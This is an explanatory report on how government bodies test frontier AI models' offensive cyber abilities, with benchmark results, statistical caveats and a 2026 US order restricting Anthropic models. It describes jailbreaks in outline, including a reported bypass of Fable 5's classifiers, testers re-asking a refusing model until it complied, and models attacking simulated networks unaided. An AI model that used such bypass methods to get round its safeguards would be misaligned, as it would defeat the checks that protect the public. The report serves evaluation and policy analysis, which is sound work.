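# Government assessments of the offensive cyber capability of frontier AI models, and their use in export and access restrictions

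## Who tests the models, and what they are testing for

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. Most customers regained access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

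Government bodies in the United States and Britain test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn how much they could help someone break into computers. They test whether a model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry an attack through a whole network. Of the four most important bodies, only the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can order a company to withhold a model from anyone, and it does not specialize in testing models.

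### The testers and the licensing office

The main American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and foreign competition. Under the mandate in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its priorities. It also examines foreign models, including for backdoors. Developers can decline to hand over a model, and the mandate gives CAISI no power to stop a release.

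The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the centre's June 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still appears as CAISI in most of the public record.

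CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that campaigns for a bigger centre, puts the figure at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, between a sixth and a fifth of the British budget, because it counts part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs the government about $350,000 a year in total, so $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty, with nothing left for computing.

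The White House has asked Congress for $27 million to fund CAISI in 2027, close to what IFP thinks a minimal centre would need. IFP estimates that doing everything the administration has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million, FedScoop reported.

CAISI has had trouble with leadership as well as money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this would let political staff soften or suppress findings, while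 others think that a centre closer to the president might get more money.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release, and studies how much they could help with cyberattacks and how well their protections hold. It exerts influence by giving advice. Its chief technology officer is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and developers give it early access and consult it on safety decisions. Like CAISI, it has no power to take a model off the market.

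The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, already oversees the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems as National Manager under *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

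The NSA's director also decides when to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd noted this in a letter on 26 June, two weeks into the suspension, that asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publishing (Budd, 2026). The NSA does not publish its budget or staff numbers. Its new role does not give it a veto, because the order's request that developers give early access is part of what R&D World (2026) reports is a "voluntary framework".

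BIS administers export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it supplies certain goods, software or know-how to foreigners. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the letter of 12 June came from the Commerce Department, and the same department later dropped the licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. BIS and CAISI are both part of that department, and Lutnick said in 2025 that he expected them to work together regularly. Because the department houses both a laboratory and a licensing office, it can act quickly on a test result, though it can also make licensing decisions without one.

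### Flaws, attacks and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a hotel's website might show each guest's booking at an address ending in a number, without checking who is asking. Anyone who changes the number can then see a stranger's booking. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the flaw. In this example, it could be a short script that tries every number and saves the bookings it finds.

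A network attack combines many steps. For example, a hotel receptionist opens an infected attachment, and the intruder finds a saved password on her computer. The intruder uses it to get into the booking server and copies every guest's card details. No single step is remarkable, and much of the skill is in working out what to try next.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving this sort of help, and they come in layers. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, runs automatic checks on conversations as they happen, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards.

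The automatic checks are classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They can also block harmless ones that look dangerous, just as a bank's fraud check can block a traveller's card because a legitimate payment abroad looks suspicious.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, for example, a user might ask for a scene in a novel where a locksmith teaches his apprentice, and receive the instructions as dialogue. Most jailbreaks work only for a narrow type of request, but testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

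### One skill for attack and defence

Attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities in the same way. They read the code, look for something the programmer assumed but never checked, build an input that breaks the assumption, and watch what the program does. Defenders often need a working exploit too, because it proves that the flaw is real and lets them test the fix later. Defenders then report the flaw and wait for a fix, while attackers use it before the fix arrives. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can therefore help both, and a classifier cannot distinguish a defender's request to check code for flaws from an attacker's.

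In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Its examples came from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came, the company said, from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic says that the maintainers have fixed all of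 these flaws, which makes them easier to check than the "thousands" more it claims to have found.

Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected defenders: eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also put up as much as $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join.

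Some of the results come from the partners. According to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the model's help, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, and Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the total across all partners at more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. This is Anthropic's own count, and the company had good reason to advertise it.

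The same update reported that checking flaws, telling the maintainers and releasing repairs now took longer than finding the flaws. The delay helps attackers, because anyone else with a comparable model could find a flaw before it is repaired, and an attacker needs only one that works. The case for Glasswing is that it lets defenders search first, while few others can. Anthropic itself expected that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread.

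Glasswing also works around the classifier's limitation by basing access on who is asking instead of on the request, so a vetted security team may ask things that the public may not. In October 2026 Anthropic made this a standing arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

### What a model can do, and what its users can get

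On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on, and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview and was similarly capable or somewhat more so. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notify the user. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's launch figures, they intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions across all these areas.

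Evaluators can measure what the underlying model can do with its safeguards off, or they can test whether the safeguards keep ordinary users from accessing that capability. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so the first measurement applies equally to both. The safeguard test is relevant almost exclusively to Fable 5.

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI took the first approach with the American models they compared with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A score obtained this way measures what someone could do with a stolen model, vetted access or a very successful jailbreak, and overstates what a subscriber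 could do. There was almost no such gap for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the test network.

It is harder to establish whether safeguards hold, because the result depends on how hard testers try to break them. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks in Anthropic's launch tests, but nobody in those tests was trying to get round the classifiers. Anthropic tested that through a bounty programme, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a short first session three days before the suspension, as Anthropic itself disclosed. Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and others on thousands of hours of attacks, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.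 It later wrote that CAISI's researchers also considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the wording is Anthropic's, and the company has an interest in a favourable assessment of its product.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. An official who knows only that someone has jailbroken the model therefore cannot tell whether the user got routine help that any other model would have given or something that only Mythos 5 can do.

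The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can fix weak safeguards, but if the underlying model is dangerous, someone has to decide who may have it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The order of 12 June was not clearly a response to either problem. The reported jailbreak was of Fable 5, yet the government also cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked with the cyber safeguards lifted and did not need a jailbreak.

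## How offensive cyber capability is measured

Most AI developers' safety policies single out two cyber dangers: models that let beginners carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks without human help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes this as an emerging consensus, though the forum is an industry body and drew on discussions among its members.

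No single test covers both dangers. Testers use short hacking puzzles, exploit-writing benchmarks, simulated company networks and trials with human volunteers. Every result depends on what the testers give the model at the start, what they count as success, and how long they let it try, which they often measure in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

### Single tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, a tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by breaking in. The flag might be in the administrator's account of a mock web shop. The model succeeds if it reports the right text, so a computer can mark the answer without anyone having to judge the quality of the attack.

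UK AISI has 96 such tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares older and newer models on 70 of them, which span four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually require more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate.

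No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the smaller budget of 2.5 million.

Models score higher with a larger token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models' results on 71 of UK AISI's tasks with a 50-million-token limit. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit. A low score on a small budget may therefore only show that the testers stopped the model early.

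### Writing exploits

Capture-the-flag tasks usually involve small targets built to be broken into. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses software that Google has spent years hardening. Its 41 tasks are real flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in the Chrome browser. The flaws date from 2024 or later, and V8's developers have fixed them all. Google still offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of them, which suggests that they are hard to exploit.

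*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives the model a short description of the flaw, the code change that fixed it, V8's source code and standard debugging tools, but no example exploit. The model is in the position of an attacker who reads a security update and targets people who have not yet installed it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use, and there is no limit on tokens, cost or the number of times it can submit work for marking.

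The score tracks 16 milestones in ascending order. The model first gets V8 to run the faulty lines, then triggers the flaw, usually causing a crash. Next it has to read and alter memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage, and then memory outside it. At the highest milestone, the model runs code of its own choosing (arbitrary code execution), which lets an attacker hijack the target.

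A program grades the exploits. For the highest milestone, it generates a random string and checks whether the exploit has written that string to a place that ordinary web-page code cannot reach. The exploit must work in three rounds, with the memory rearranged each time, so a fixed address, such as one copied from an old write-up, fails. Models submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses in the main tests, and none earned credit. Each model gets three runs per flaw and is credited with a milestone if any run reaches it.

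Scoring by milestones shows differences that a simple pass mark would hide. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27. The gap was wider for arbitrary code execution, which Mythos Preview achieved on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. GPT-5.5 did achieve it once when run inside OpenAI's own coding tool, but the other seven publicly available models never did. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley free credits to run its models, though they say it had no part in the measurements.

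UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in July 2026 for their joint assessment of Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and that GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 24%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

The 32% therefore cannot be a share of finished exploits. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores the benchmark as the average share of milestones reached. If the government figure works the same way, Kimi K3 reached an average of about five of the 16 milestones per flaw, roughly what a model earns for running the faulty code and triggering the flaw. The last milestones are much harder, so this is less than a third of the way to a working attack. When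 Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically controlled memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200.

ExploitBench leaves out the beginning and end of a real operation. The model gets the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw. It also does not have to evade security software or attack a target whose exact version is unknown. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

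Public benchmarks tend to leave out the search for flaws. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most measure exploit-writing. None of them both tests how well models discover flaws in source code and leaves room for higher scores. Indirect evidence of how well models find flaws is mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also put a lot of new money into looking for them. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The jailbreak behind the June directive reportedly got Fable 5 to identify flaws, the skill on which public tests offer the least guidance.

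### Attacks on a simulated network

UK AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. UK AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can try an attack from first access to final goal.

UK AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers divided into four parts. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and a goal, and has to find the route itself. The testers tell it whether it has reached the goal, but not how far along it is. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens,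 which UK AISI says cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026.

Testers report the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. In April 2026, UK AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview reached the end in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

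The two Mythos Preview results come from different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages in its development. According to Epoch AI, the Glasswing partners received the stronger one. Some people who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on results from the weaker checkpoint, so a model's name alone does not always identify which version was tested.

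Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the July assessment, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine averaged only about step 15.

A low average does not show what stopped a model. The model may lack the skill for one step, or it may lose track of a long plan, and UK AISI says it cannot tell which from the step counts. Its other range, "Cooling Tower", covers industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result did not show whether it could attack machinery. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

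### What ten attempts can show

Ten is a small number. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate of 30%, but luck could easily produce the same result for a model with a true rate of 20% or 50%. The Wilson method is a standard way to calculate which true rates are plausible. If *p* is the observed share of successes and *n* the number of attempts, the 95% interval is

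$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%. Applied to the published counts for The Last Ones, the formula gives these intervals:

| Model | Published by | Finished | Average steps | 95% interval for the true rate |
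|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI, April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | UK AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | UK AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not stated | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not stated | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | NIST, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2% to 40% |

The two Mythos Preview intervals overlap a great deal. If both checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still appear by chance 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). UK AISI had other reasons to call the newer one stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower, but the jump from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. Similarly, Kimi K3's one success shows that it can finish the range, but not whether its success rate is closer to 2% or 40%.

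The ExploitBench gap is much less likely to be due to chance. The interval for 0 successes in 41 runs from 0% to about 9%, and the interval for 20 in 41 runs from about 34% to 64%.

How testers score repeated attempts can affect a result as much as how many attempts they allow. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and, according to Epoch AI, counts a range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. That model could score 10% on a range under UK AISI's method but would probably pass it under OpenAI's.

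These intervals also reflect only the variation between attempts on one network. Ten attempts on The Last Ones, or even a hundred more, would not show how a model performs on a different kind of network. Testing on many networks would help. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that builds ranges automatically from known vulnerabilities and has produced 1,148 ranges. Models in its tests often got into the first machine but failed to extend the attack. However, its networks are also simplified, and each attack follows a single line from one machine to the next.

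### What a finished range attack supports

UK AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. In July, NIST used almost the same words about Kimi K3, based on that model's single success. A single success shows that a model can do something, but it does not support a claim about well-defended networks, and UK AISI said that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against those.

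The most important limitation of a range is that its builders deliberately include a way through the network. One scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, includes factory-set passwords on network equipment and passwords that staff reuse on several systems. Many real companies have such weaknesses, but a model might search a well-run network for a week and find nothing it can use.

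The Last Ones also has no penalty for raising alarms. A model can try thousands of passwords, whereas in a company with working alarms the first few dozen attempts might lock the account and prompt an investigation. Nobody on the range resets stolen passwords or disconnects infected machines. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

Other features of the test make models look weaker than they could be. Of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones, the oldest and newest stopped improving before 100 million tokens, but the other three were still improving at that point. An attempt cost $85, and a criminal group could afford to spend far more. It could also have a skilled person work with the model, and choose the easiest target among thousands of companies. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that tests of peak ability are incomplete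 without a cost limit, because defenders have to work within a budget. Peak ability may still be the better guide for an attacker who needs one success and can pay for many failures.

A range result is therefore good evidence about neglected networks, which are common, but weak evidence about better-defended targets such as banks and power companies. Testers can learn more about those targets by adding a defender to the range, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* does with a second AI model that opposes the attacker. They can also use a real system. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several that nobody had planted. Finding mistakes with the owner's help is still easier than attacking a system whose owner is fighting back.

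### People with and without AI

Ranges test a model working alone. To find out whether AI turns beginners into capable attackers, UK AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a trial with human volunteers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people of different skill levels were given three simulated attacks to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half, chosen at random, had AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The difference in performance between the two groups is called uplift.

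Uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge with AI took less than half as long as those without it, but this difference was not statistically significant either. AI helped most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues take this to mean that it taught novices the basics and kept them going.

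Chatbots may have made a difference despite these results. The trial split 157 people by skill as well as by access to AI, and a moderate effect can easily go undetected in groups that small, just as it can in ten attempts on a cyber range.

Data from a hacking contest suggest that experts may gain more from AI than novices. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports figures from Hack The Box, the company behind the contest, for 1,078 teams. The best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI agents, while weaker teams did worse. But these are a vendor's figures, and the company did not assign AI to teams at random, so the 120 teams that used it may have differed from the other 958 in other ways.

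RAND followed up its trial within a month with *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code on the same challenges. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude run commands by itself, and the test used models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the volunteers had been allowed eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process froze.

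The follow-up had no volunteers and no control group, so its claim about novices is an inference from the fact that anyone who can install the tool could type the same prompts. That seems reasonable for these challenges. The inference is weaker for a real attack, where a novice would have to choose a target, get in, and recognise when the model had gone wrong. The comparison was also flawed because one model used progress that another had left on the target system, which saved it time and money.

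The two studies together show that a careful human trial can go out of date within months. RAND finished collecting data in January and published in May, and by then the chatbots it had tested were no longer the best tools a novice could use.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Half of the volunteers with AI had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of those volunteers had to try at least three more times. The result of a human trial should reflect refusals, because a criminal using the same chatbot would face them too.

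In a test of the model itself, refusals would hide what it can do, so CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' safeguards when they assessed Kimi K3. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a model with strong safeguards for a harmless one, or misjudged its lead over a rival with weaker safeguards.

Only the developer can switch off safeguards that run on its own servers, so CAISI and UK AISI need its cooperation to test a model without them. They do not need this cooperation for open-weight models. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times until it complied.

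### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, which makes it no longer useful for comparing them. This has already happened to UK AISI's single tasks. Six of them would take an expert more than eight hours. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. UK AISI keeps that budget partly because success rates without it are too high to show how long a task has to be before a model begins to fail, but it acknowledges that results under this budget understate what the models can do.

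Saturation can also hide a real lead. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturation. ExploitBench and other newer tests then showed a large gap. The highest achievable score can also be lower than 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark, estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 tasks have a solution.

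The Last Ones is also nearing saturation. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished it, including one that did so in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 7 of 10. UK AISI says that ranges without defences will soon fail to separate the strongest models, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues also call for active defenders, but warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

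## How models are compared and a lead is put into months

One model can lead on hacking puzzles while another leads on exploit-writing, so a list of test results does not show which is the more capable attacker. CAISI combines the results into one score per model and uses the scores to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. UK AISI estimates the same kind of lag by looking for an older model with matching results.

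### One score from many tasks

CAISI's method, item response theory, comes from human exams. If students answer different sets of questions, percentage scores are unfair to those who got a harder set. Examiners can correct for this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

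Ability and difficulty share one scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and every 400 points on it multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. If *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})/400}$$

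A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time, which is odds of 1. If the model's ability is 400 points lower, the odds fall to 0.1, which is a chance of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If it is 200 points lower, the odds are 0.32 and the chance is about 24%.

The same gap in points makes less difference on easier tasks:

| Stronger model's success rate | Model 200 points lower | Model 400 points lower |
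|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |

Two models 400 points apart therefore look almost alike on a test that the stronger one has nearly saturated.

CAISI records which models solved which tasks, then calculates the ability and difficulty scores that best fit those results. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The method can also estimate results for tasks a model wasn't run on. CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its capture-the-flag tasks and used the fit to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

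The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability and that a task hard for one model is hard for all of them. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well, but some of its own results fit the assumption poorly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were close on ExploitBench, at 41% and 38%, but far apart on capture-the-flag tasks, at 71% and 48%, a difference that a combined score does not show.

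### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date, then draws one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, which CAISI treats as the first frontier model that could reason. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time between the American line reaching a score and the Chinese line reaching it. If the lines are parallel, the lag in months is the gap in points divided by the points the American line gains each month.

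In an example published in May 2026, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a margin of 28 points. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. The scores give equal weight to five domains, only one of which is cyber. A gap of 460 points over eight months is about 57 points a month. If American models had gained 40 points a month, the same gap would have equaled a lead of eleven and a half months. At 80 points a month, the lead would have been under six months.

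A straight line also hides sudden jumps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 999. If GPT-5 scored close to 800, American models gained about 200 points between August and February, then another 261 by April, when GPT-5.5 came out. More than half of the "eight-month" gap would have opened in about two months. CAISI draws a band around each line to show which other straight lines would fit the data, but it does not show whether a straight line was the right choice.

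The lag also depends on when someone measures it. Agencies usually test a Chinese model soon after its release, when the lag is smallest. If American models keep improving, the lag then grows until a better Chinese model appears.

### CAISI's verdicts on Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced CAISI's first comparison in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best of three DeepSeek models, but the comparison did not put this lead into months. The government used the result politically from the start, when Lutnick said the report showed that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

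In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, an older cyber benchmark, the same share as DeepSeek's V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On another benchmark, CVE-Bench, it scored 14 percentage points above V3.1 and 15 below GPT-5. CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1.

The choice of tests mattered even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI's suggested eight. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a smaller gap. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and some of those tests were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on them. This makes CAISI's estimate more credible, although it still depends on which skills were chosen for testing.

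CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used a separate fit for cyber tasks. It found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both appeared in those four months, and GLM-5.2 was further behind the newer models than a four-month lag might suggest. It scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

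Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and NIST based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores drew on more tasks and a wider range of skills, so Kimi K3's score has a wider margin of error. If Kimi K3 is better at writing exploits than at other kinds of attack, its score is also too high, and the margin of error does not account for that. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The agencies did not name those models, so outsiders cannot use their release dates to convert the gap into months.

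In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. This small difference is nearly three times the standard error CAISI gave, so the margins around these scores may not include all the variation between test set-ups.

### UK AISI's estimate for open-weight models

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

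On single tasks at all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The low end of the 4 to 7 month range comes from single tasks and the high end from simulated networks, so the range is not a margin of error. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro arguably falls outside the range. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on that test must be at least seven months.

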